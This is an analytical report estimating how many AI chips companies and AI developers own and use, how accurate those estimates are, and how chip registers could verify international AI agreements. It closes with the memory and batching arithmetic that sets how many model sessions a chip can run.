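Epoch thought Omdia's total for Nvidia was too low, possibly because it covered only part of the year. Epoch therefore used only the proportions between the five companies and scaled them to add up to 45%. It then converted shares of total revenue into shares of data-centre revenue, which was about 88% of the total. For Meta, a rounded average of 9.5% becomes 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%.

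A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the correction is:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is 50% and d is between 5% and 10%, hyperscalers get 3–6% more chips than their share of revenue implies. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares themselves.

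### Checking Meta's share against its spending

Epoch had no comparable analyst estimates for 2025, so it checked the 2024 shares against capital spending. This works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mostly on Nvidia. It works less well for Google, which also spends heavily on data centres for its own TPUs, and for Amazon, because a good part of its spending goes on warehouses.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $193.7 billion in the year to January 2026, and Meta's capital spending in 2025 was $72 billion:

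- At an 11% share, Meta spent $21.3 billion with Nvidia, or 30% of its capital spending.
- At a 13% share, it spent $25.2 billion, or 35%.

Epoch calculated that an 11% share would mean a smaller part of Meta's spending went to Nvidia in 2025 than in 2024. That seemed unlikely because AI was driving the growth in spending, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%.

The case for the increase is fairly thin. Epoch's second model, which estimates purchases from Nvidia directly from capital spending, gave 11% for Meta and 18%, not 21%, for Microsoft. Nvidia's revised figures suggest an even lower number. The August version of Hyperscale exceeds the cloud providers' share by only 6 to 9 percentage points in the first four quarters of the table, and Meta should account for most of that gap. This is a weak test, though, because "about 50%" could easily be two or three points off.

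Meta's stated plan fits the higher share, 13%, better than 11%. In January 2024 the company said it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 12.5% of the 2.7 million that Epoch thinks Nvidia sold. Omdia's estimate of 224,000 would be about 8%. Meta never confirmed that it had carried out the plan, so the gap of 116,000 chips could mean that Meta bought fewer than it intended or that Omdia missed some. The choice between 11% and 13% matters less than this gap, because two percentage points of Nvidia's 2025 revenue come to about 90,000 B200s.

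The estimate of Oracle's share relies more on judgement. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, half as much as Meta, but it leases its data centres and says the "vast majority" of its spending is on equipment. Epoch therefore puts Oracle's share at 7–8%, slightly more than half of Meta's. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. This is plausible, because Oracle's largest site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 by September.

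All these estimates depend on the same Nvidia total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that two companies' intervals can therefore overlap even when it is fairly certain which company has more chips. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch estimates, Microsoft and Meta both have fewer, and Microsoft still has more than Meta.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and the Owners explorer assigns those chips to the cloud companies. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use. An analyst can't tell from a list of owners how much computing power OpenAI has.

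Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much is available to five American developers. It relies on indirect evidence such as electrical capacity and spending. The latest figures are for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and DeepMind's assumed share |
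| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and the lab's assumed share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | Known data centres |

The post that launched the explorer gave 615,000 for SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI. The difference is well within the interval.

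OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An analyst has to know what these figures measure before converting them into chips. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they refer to IT power, which covers servers and networking but not cooling. If they included cooling, the 2025 estimate would fall to just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

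The mix of chips matters as well. Epoch's central estimate of OpenAI's IT power is 1,950 megawatts, slightly above the disclosed figure:

- If all of it went to H100s, at 1,453 watts each, it would be enough for 1.34 million.
- If it all went to B200s, at 2,090 watts each, it would be enough for 933,000 chips, or 2.36 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch gets 1.74 million by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. So the estimate still depends partly on sales data, though not on Nvidia's prices.

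### Spending as a second route

Reported spending on cloud computing provides a check:

H100-equivalents = annual spending rate ÷ (price per hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on compute at the end of 2024, at a price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent-hour, which implies 209,000 H100-equivalents. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

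The same method would have been badly wrong for some contracts from 2026. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. An analyst using the old price of $1.95 would have estimated about 650,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the real number.

The 2025 estimate for Anthropic has a different weakness. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPUs. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at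 the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total of around a million is credible.

It is also unclear whether an AI developer's total should include the hardware that cloud companies use to sell access to its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI leaves that hardware out of OpenAI's total. Including it could add up to 25%. Epoch does include such hardware in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it.

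### How the error grows

Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing power goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind uses 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% of the total. It counts part of the cloud half because Google Cloud sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Neither the 35% nor the 57% comes from a disclosure. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing power, which would leave only 10% for all of Google's other internal uses, including advertising and consumer versions of Gemini.

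The full calculation for Google DeepMind is:

5.0 million owned × 69% in operation × 46% for DeepMind = 1.58 million

The intervals get wider at each step, and the last column of this table divides the top of each interval by the bottom:

| Quantity (H100-equivalents) | Median | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.4 |
| In operation at Google | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million | 1.7 |
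| Used by DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Owned by Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | 1.5 |
| In operation at Meta | 1.72 million | 1.31–2.29 million | 1.7 |
| Used by Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |

Dividing a company's chips between its AI lab and other uses adds more uncertainty than estimating how many chips it has. For Meta, the other main use is recommending posts and advertisements. The upper end of OpenAI's interval is only 1.75 times the lower end because its power figure is already for OpenAI's own use.

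Chips can also change users without being sold. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The deal would not have changed a chip count based on Nvidia's or SpaceX's purchases.

### Chips that aren't running

The 69% figure for Google accounts for chips that were still in transit, in storage or being installed. Epoch assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold, and calculates how much of Google's end-of-year stock the company had bought at least that long before the end of the year. The figure for Meta is 74%.

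Epoch AI says detailed evidence on these delays is lacking, and the delays vary with the type of chip. Overheating racks held up many installations of Blackwell chips for months in early 2025, after cloud companies had received the servers. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's claim that its largest customers got Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took.

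Applying one typical delay to all chips can also produce an error. Suppose cumulative sales rose from 10 million to 30 million chips in a year (invented numbers). If every chip waited a year before entering service, 10 million would be running at the end of that year. If two-thirds waited a year and the rest entered service immediately, a third of the 20 million new chips would also be running, for a total of 16.7 million.

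Very long delays are unlikely to last, because idle chips are expensive. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave times its purchases to arrive shortly before it has the power to run them. It estimates that CoreWeave owned 520,000 chips at the end of 2025 and had deployed 497,000 of them, leaving about 23,000 undeployed. Epoch also gives a figure of 79,000 undeployed chips, which can't be right because, by Epoch's own assumptions, these chips were meant for 58–80 megawatts of new capacity, enough for only about 26,000 to 38,000.

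Epoch's calculation for Google and Meta adjusts only for the installation delay, so it still counts broken chips. If 5% of Google's installed chips were awaiting repair at any moment, the number running would fall from 3.42 million to 3.25 million, a small change compared with the estimate's interval.

Owners also retire old chips, and CoreWeave's figures provide a way to estimate how many. It had 17,000 chips and 10 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2022, and 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts a year later. Nearly all the new chips were probably H100s, which need about 1,472 watts each:

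| Old chips retired in 2023 | H100s added, from the chip count | H100s added, from the power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 41,000 |
| Half | 44,500 | 44,200 |
| All | 53,000 | 48,000 |

The two methods agree only if CoreWeave retired about half of its old chips, which is what Epoch assumes.

Chip retirements have had little effect on the world's total computing power so far. The stock has grown so fast that chips sold by the end of 2022 made up only about 3% of the total at the end of 2025. Retirements will matter more if growth slows and owners start to retire the far larger numbers of H100s they bought in 2023 and 2024.

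### Counting chips from electricity

A data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run, so an analyst can estimate the number without knowing what anyone bought:

chips = facility power ÷ (IT power per chip × cooling factor)

The cooling factor is the ratio of a building's total power to its IT power, and Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7. The last column here assumes 1.3:

| Chip | Chip alone | With server and networking | With cooling |
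|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 700 W | 1,472 W | 1,914 W |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2,080 W | 2,704 W |
| B300 | 1,400 W | 2,258 W | 2,935 W |

Suppose a company has a 100-megawatt grid connection and fills the building with B200s:

- 100 megawatts ÷ 2,704 watts = about 37,000 chips

With a cooling factor of 1.1 the estimate would be 44,000 chips, and with 1.7 it would be 28,000. Ignoring cooling would give 48,000, and dividing by the power of the chip alone would give 83,000. If the building held H100s instead, it would have 52,000 of them but little more than half the total computing power.

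The figure of 1,472 watts per chip comes from CoreWeave, one of the few companies to publish both its chip count and its power capacity. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips, nearly all H100s and H200s, and 290 megawatts. For 2025 it published only its capacity, which grew by 490 megawatts. Epoch AI converted that into about 247,000 chips, mostly by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling.

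Epoch checked its estimate of CoreWeave's chips against the company's revenue. At typical rents and 80% utilisation, the estimated chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The agreement is encouraging, but an error in the assumed rent could offset an error in the number of chips. A second check used Epoch's estimate of 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the Abilene campus. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch's estimate of 781,000.

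Epoch AI multiplies the power of all the chips sold worldwide by 2.5 to allow for other equipment and cooling, and gets about 30 gigawatts as of 2025. Its Owners explorer puts the multiple at roughly 2, which would give 24 gigawatts. Both multiples are reasonable, since the table above gives 2.7 for the H100 and 2.1 for the B300. But the difference limits what analysts could learn from a global power count. Exactly 24 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity, for example, could run every chip sold if the multiple is 2, but only four-fifths of them if it is 2.5.

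### Permits and satellite images

When a company doesn't publish its power capacity, permits and satellite images can help researchers estimate it. A permit for gas turbines or backup generators normally lists the number of units and how much power each can produce. The total is an upper limit, because companies install spares and may never build everything the permit allows.

Satellite images show when a building gets its roof, substation and cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling units indicates the IT power. A hypothetical site with 40 units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat has 80 megawatts of cooling, enough for about 38,000 B200s, or 31,000 if a fifth of the units are spares. The images don't show which chips are inside or whether the racks are full.

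Satellite images are most useful for dating an expansion. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt of capacity at the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. The estimate for the end of 2025 depended on whether the second group of 110,000 chips at its Colossus 2 site, equivalent to about 278,000 H100s, was already running. Epoch AI used a model based on satellite images, which indicated that the site still had only its first 110,000 chips in January. It therefore estimated a one-in-three chance that any of the second group was running at the end of the year. The resulting interval for SpaceX is the narrowest among the five developers.

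The Owners explorer bases its SpaceXAI figure on data-centre capacity rather than purchases, so it probably understates how many chips the company owned. Researchers can't yet check the world total by counting data centres, because the ones Epoch tracks hold only a minority of the world's AI chips.

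## How accurate the estimates are, and what they would miss

Chip makers occasionally publish a number that tests an outside estimate:

| Chips | Estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025, outside China | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, same period | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |
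| Cambricon Siyuan 590 in 2025, from its market price | 81,000–108,000 | about 110,000 | 2–27% too low |
| Nvidia H20s left unsold in April 2025 | 600,000–700,000 | a $1.9 billion write-down, no count | unknown |

Only the Trainium2 estimate was a prediction, because it was published before the company's figure. Epoch AI already had Nvidia's totals when it released its model, and the Cambricon range is a reconstruction of what an analyst could have calculated from the price.

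### Nvidia: Hopper and Blackwell

Epoch AI converts Jensen Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs to 3 million packages because small print on his slide noted that each package contains two GPUs. An analyst who missed the small print would have thought Epoch's estimate of 2.54 million packages was 58% too low. The price also rules out 6 million packages. At Epoch's central prices, 2.54 million packages brought in about $100 billion. Spread over 6 million packages, that revenue would be under $17,000 each, about half the lowest price in Epoch's range.

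The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back to almost what it had been. An analyst without Huang's figure could have been much further off. Dividing Epoch's $126 billion estimate of Hopper revenue by SemiAnalysis's price of $24,000 gives 5.25 million chips, 31% too many.

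Blackwell is the better test because Epoch left that mismatch unresolved, and rounding alone can't explain it. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, the true number was at least 5.5 million dies, or 2.75 million packages, and Epoch's estimate would still be at least 8% too low.

One possible cause is that Epoch assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $8.8 billion, enough to buy 223,000 Blackwells, or about half of the missing 460,000. Another possible cause is that Epoch's Blackwell prices are too high, since cheaper versions may have made up more of the sales than it assumed. But even the lowest prices in its ranges give only 2.87 million chips. Together, the two causes could account for the whole gap, since with the extra revenue, an average price of $36,000 instead of $39,000 gives 3 million chips.

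The combined chip count for the two generations overstates the model's accuracy. The model gives 6.84 million chips, only 2% below Huang's 7 million. But a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the two errors don't cancel out in computing power. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is 10.7 million, 7% below the 11.6 million from Huang's figures.

### Amazon: dividing by two guesses

Amazon designs Trainium2 for its own data centres and doesn't sell the chips, so there are no sales to divide by a price. For its first estimate, in early January 2026, Epoch started from data centres instead. It used satellite images and Amazon's statements to count the chips at two campuses belonging to Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, and then scaled up:

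total = chips at the two campuses ÷ Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2s ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s

Epoch's central estimates were 714,000 chips in Indiana and 320,000 in Mississippi, or about 1.03 million. It had much less evidence for the two shares. SemiAnalysis had estimated that about 15% of Anthropic's Trainium capacity was older than the two campuses, which suggested that Rainier's share was at most 85%. Epoch called its range for Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s a "rough guess". The total depends heavily on both:

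| Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all chips | Total Trainium2s |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 2.46 million |
| 77.5% | 75% | 1.78 million |
| 85% | 90% | 1.35 million |

Epoch's current version of this calculation has a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. The low ends of both shares would give the original 2.5 million.

On 5 February Amazon announced "1.4 million chips landed". If the campus counts were right, the two campuses held 74% of all Trainium2s, so both shares were close to the top of their ranges. The campus counts may also have been too high, particularly for Mississippi, where Epoch's interval is 190,000 to 540,000 chips.

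Amazon's figure is also open to interpretation, because "landed" could mean delivered or in operation, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million" on the results call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch suggests allowing for an error of about 10%. Even if Amazon had 10% more chips than it announced, Epoch's first estimate would have been over 60% too high. Epoch replaced that estimate with Amazon's figure in March.

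A forecast that didn't depend on either share came much closer. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis's production chart implies that output in 2025 was four times that of 2024, which adds about 275,000 chips for 2024 and brings the total to 1.38 million. The forecast was partly lucky, because Amazon could have changed its orders during the year and packaged chips still have to be delivered. But packaging figures cover every Trainium2, regardless of who uses it.

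Anthropic's share of Trainium2 chips is still uncertain. Epoch AI later calculated that if Trainium2s accounted for half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, Anthropic used about 58% of all Trainium2s, or roughly 810,000 chips. Epoch counts more than that at the two campuses. Filling both campuses would take about 0.9 gigawatts, or 64% of Anthropic's capacity, which is within the range Epoch allows. Anthropic's share of the chips may therefore be higher than 58%, unless other customers use part of the Mississippi site.

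The correction removed about 1.1 million chips, or 720,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 5% of the world total Epoch published in January. Amazon's disclosure also didn't cover its older chips. Estimates of how many it added in 2024 range from 200,000 to about 1 million, though even the higher number would be equivalent to only about 200,000 H100s.

### Nvidia's H20 write-down

When the American government restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for that quarter. Of this, $1.9 billion was for H20s in inventory and $2.6 billion was for orders it had already placed with suppliers (Nvidia, 2025).

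Epoch AI divides the $1.9 billion, which matches the filing, by the cost of making an H20 to get 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Dividing the full $4.5 billion by the same cost would give 1.4 to 1.7 million, but much of what Nvidia had ordered never became H20s.

The result implies a production cost of $2,700–3,200 per chip. At Epoch's central price of $11,400, Nvidia would have earned a gross margin of 72–76% on the H20. Its company-wide margin that quarter was 71.3%, excluding the charge, so the cost is plausible.

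Lost sales provide another check. Nvidia said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, the total of about $10.5 billion equals 810,000 to 1.05 million chips. Nvidia had plausibly already finished more than half of them and ordered parts for the rest.

But the note doesn't separate finished chips from unfinished ones or from spare memory. If a quarter of the $1.9 billion was for unfinished chips and parts, Nvidia had only about 490,000 finished H20s. Epoch points out that other reports also give a figure of 600,000–700,000, but those reports are independent support only if their sources didn't do the same calculation.

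### Which inputs fail

Prices were the most common problem. They explain the Cambricon shortfall and probably part of the Blackwell error, and Epoch had to adjust them to get the Hopper count right. Rental prices are no more reliable, as Google's 2026 contract with SpaceX showed. Still, most price errors were smaller than a third.

Assumed shares caused the largest error. The estimate of Amazon's total started from a fairly good count of two campuses, but it was poor because it also relied on two assumed shares multiplied together. Estimates of how many chips Google's and Meta's AI labs use have the same weakness, and they haven't been checked against any disclosure.

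Estimates of the mix of chip versions may be just as unreliable. Epoch revised its TPU model in January 2026, mostly by changing the mix, and this added about 770,000 H100-equivalents to its estimate for 2024 and 2025. The Trainium2 correction two months later removed slightly less than that. The world total barely changed because the two revisions happened to go in opposite directions.

None of the errors came from the revenue that companies report. Analysts went wrong when they divided that revenue or converted it into chips.

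Five cases are too few to give a typical error, and they aren't a representative sample, because Nvidia and Cambricon publish far more than most chip designers. Google and Huawei have never released a total, so outsiders can't tell whether Epoch's estimates for them are closer to the Hopper result or to the Trainium2 one.

Estimates can also miss whole families of chips. In March 2026 Meta disclosed that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, which Epoch's sales data leave out. Most were probably early versions, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch thinks all the families it omits together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

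### How large a stock could go unnoticed

A 10% error in a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, more than the 1.74 million that Epoch attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. Analysts could therefore overlook as much computing power as OpenAI uses without the world total looking wrong. This is realistic, because even for Nvidia, the best-documented seller, the 7% shortfall comes to about 860,000 H100-equivalents, half of OpenAI's capacity.

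Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, which implies it was about 6.7 million a year earlier. A 10% error would then have been 670,000, more than the 384,000 that OpenAI had. If the percentage error stays the same, the amount of hardware the estimate could miss grows in proportion to the stock. But the largest developers become easier to notice each year because they are growing faster than the stock.

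Several kinds of chips are missing from the records or hard to locate:

- **Made but not sold:** the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025. The unsold H20s added only about 100,000 H100-equivalents.
- **Sold, but not where the records suggest:** smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 3% of the world stock.
- **Made by designers outside the data:** up to about 2 million H100-equivalents, if the omitted families are just under Epoch's 10% limit.

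Component supply limits how many chips could be missing from the sales data. The four designers that Epoch tracks used about 90% of the HBM made in 2025, leaving about $3.5 billion worth. At $15 a gigabyte and a packaging yield of 80%, that is enough for 650,000 B300s or 975,000 B200s, equivalent to 1.6 to 2.5 million H100s. Packaging capacity would have allowed slightly more. The real number must be well below this limit because other designers and Chinese buyers took some of the memory. But component data alone can't rule out an unrecorded stock as large as OpenAI's.

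Finding where chips are is harder than finding who bought them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the two using Epoch's data. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents (78%) to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Epoch searched only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which they equate to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. That conversion fits a site full of B200s, since 10 megawatts can power only about 5,200 actual H100s. Many ordinary data centres are below 10 megawatts, so failing to locate chips by satellite is not evidence that anyone has hidden them. Deliberate concealment would make all these methods less reliable, as *Verifying International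 Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges.

### Accounting for chips like nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They can't search a whole country for missing uranium, so they compare what its facilities should have with what is actually there. Applied to chips, the calculation is:

unaccounted for = chips produced − chips at known places − chips scrapped or lost

In Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents have a known owner and 1.12 million are attributed to China. The remaining 3.4 million, roughly, belong to smaller companies, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

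The remainder is far less certain than the total, because a 10% error in production changes the remainder by 60%. If production was 10% lower than Epoch estimates, the remainder would be 1.4 million, and if it was 10% higher, 5.4 million.

A more basic problem is that Epoch estimates most owners' holdings by dividing up the sellers' totals, so the remainder is largely sales that it hasn't assigned to anyone. Chips that never appeared in the sales figures would be missing from both the total and the holdings subtracted from it. The method could reveal them only if one group counted chips at the factory and another counted them where they are installed.

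Serial numbers would make both counts much more exact. Suppose a factory registers 1 million chips, inspectors find 950,000 of them, and owners have scrapped 20,000. Exactly 30,000 are missing, and inspectors could look up which ones and who last had them. If the production figure were instead an estimate with a 10% margin of error, the same subtraction could give anything from 130,000 missing chips to 70,000 more chips accounted for than the factory made. A register would also reveal when two owners claimed to have the same chip.

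Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of chips. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 5% of them aren't there, a random check of 100 serial numbers has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, the chance is 63%, and it takes about 300 checks to reach 95%. But these checks only show whether the declared chips are present, so they would miss undeclared chips somewhere else.

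*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible treaty under which countries would report the location and serial number of every advanced AI chip. They would keep data-centre chips in declared factories, data centres and storage sites, except for short periods in transit, and inspectors would verify that "not many" such chips are in use elsewhere. Estimates from sales data are useless for this check if "many" means 10,000 chips, and barely good enough if it means a million.

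Seals could reduce the number of repeat inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to the tamper-evident seals that nuclear inspectors use to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 of these seals. A seal on a server rack could work the same way, although data-centre staff open racks for repairs far more often than anyone opens a container of stored uranium.

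### Watching the factories

A chip register can't be more accurate than the factory production counts it relies on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes documenting every transfer of components along the supply chain and putting inspectors and cameras in chip factories to check that each factory has the capacity it claims and isn't making or distributing chips without authorisation. It also proposes inventory audits, which would cover stocks like the unsold H200s and H20s.

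Packaging is a good stage to count chips because each package that passes its tests is one chip. Inspectors could compare the number of registered chips with the memory and packaging wafers the factories used. Analysts already make this kind of comparison with assumed yields, but inspectors could use the actual ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and six would track production, but only three include factory inspections. Without inspections, the register would depend on the manufacturers' own reports.

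*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is confident that new chips can be tracked, because so few companies can make them and governments could halt production as a last resort. It is much less confident about finding existing chips, and expects an agreement to fail there first if the amount of computing power it had to control became smaller. That judgement fits the sales data, which are far better for estimating totals than locations. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments and companies would accept the inspections, and it excludes gaming chips. The paper also doubts that shared export controls would hold if a country later decided to break the agreement.

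A register would help only with chips made after it began, unless owners also declared their old ones. If it started in January 2027, with 45 million H100-equivalents already in the world, and annual sales continued to grow 2.5-fold, the older chips would make up 42% of the total after one year and 17% after two, ignoring retirements. But a 10% error in counting the older chips would still be 4.5 million H100-equivalents until their owners scrapped them.

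## How many copies of a model one chip can run

Even an exact count of a company's chips wouldn't show how many copies of a model they run, partly because "copy" can mean several things. People also speak of "instances" of a model, and the word covers at least four quantities:

- A replica is one loaded set of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on a group of chips.
- A session is one stream of text that a replica is generating at a given moment. One replica can run many sessions at once.
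- An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task. It may sit idle while it waits for a software test to finish or a person to reply.
- A human-worker equivalent is the amount of work one person would do in the same time.

Hardware and software determine how many replicas and sessions a chip can run. The number of agents also depends on how much of their time they spend waiting, and the number of worker equivalents also depends on how much useful work the model does.

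### What has to fit in memory

A language model writes one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. For each new token, the chips use the model's weights and the key-value cache, which stores results from all the earlier text in the session. Each replica of the model keeps one set of weights in memory, however many sessions it runs, but each session needs its own cache, which grows with every token.

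Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives a formula for the size of the cache:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 counts the two kinds of result the model stores, keys and values. Heads are parts of a layer that work in parallel. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (weights), has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, it stores 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token.

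Suppose a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory between them, holds this model at one byte per parameter:

- The weights take 70 GB, which leaves 570 GB for caches.
- A session of 10,000 tokens needs 3.3 GB, so about 170 fit.
- A session of 100,000 tokens needs 33 GB, so 17 fit.

These are upper limits, because the chips also need some memory for calculations in progress.

The same server could hold more replicas, but every extra set of weights leaves less room for sessions:

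| Replicas | Chips per replica | Memory left for caches | Sessions of 10,000 tokens | Sessions of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 570 GB | 173 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 500 GB | 152 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 360 GB | 108 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 80 GB | 24 | 0 |

The server can run only about a seventh as many 10,000-token sessions with eight replicas as with one, so the number of replicas is a poor measure of how much work a model can do.

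Serving software can also waste memory. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) found that the systems of the time used only 20–38% of their cache memory for actual text. At that rate, the server would have run 35 to 66 of the shorter sessions instead of 173. The paper proposed allocating memory in small blocks as a session grows. According to Singh, this cuts the waste to under 4%, and most serving software now does it.

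Sessions that begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, can share that part of the cache. If the first 8,000 of each session's 10,000 tokens were the same, the server would store them once and have room for about 865 sessions.

The design of the model matters more than its size. These figures come from Singh and from Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek:

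| Model | Parameters | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 0.82 MB |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 0.33 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 0.52 MB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.07 MB |

DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B but needs about a fifth as much cache, because it stores the keys and values in compressed form.

Some newer models reduce memory use further. In Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, most layers keep a summary that stays the same size however long the text is, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Memory use still grows in practice, because serving software saves a copy of the summary about every 32,000 tokens in case it has to resume from that point.

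### Why sessions share the work

To produce a token, the chips have to read the weights from memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore use batching, in which the chips produce the next token for many sessions in one pass. One reading of the weights then serves every session, although the chips must still read each session's cache separately. If reading from memory is the only limit, the speed is:

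tokens per second per session = memory speed ÷ (weights + sessions × cache per session)

An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so eight read 26.8. For the single replica of Llama 3 70B with 10,000-token sessions, the formula gives:

| Sessions | Tokens per second per session | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 366 | 366 |
| 10 | 261 | 2,610 |
| 50 | 115 | 5,730 |
| 173 | 42 | 7,280 |

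Running 173 sessions at once instead of one raises total output 20-fold but makes each session almost nine times slower. The operator has to choose between many slow sessions and a few fast ones, and outsiders rarely know what it chose.

Real systems fall well short of these speeds. The same calculation gives about 1,500 tokens a second for a single session of GLM-5, another large Chinese model, on eight B200s, but the fastest setup SemiAnalysis measured reached 494.

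### From tokens to sessions

An analyst who knows how much text a company generates can skip the memory calculation:

sessions at once = total output tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per session

DeepSeek is one of the few companies to have published both inputs. DeepSeek released figures for its V3 and R1 models, which share one architecture, covering the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025. It ran them on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified for sale in China:

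- 168 billion output tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds = 1.94 million tokens per second
- At 20–22 tokens per second each, that is 88,000 to 97,000 sessions.
- An average of 226.75 servers × 8 chips = 1,814 chips
- So each chip ran about 49 to 54 sessions.

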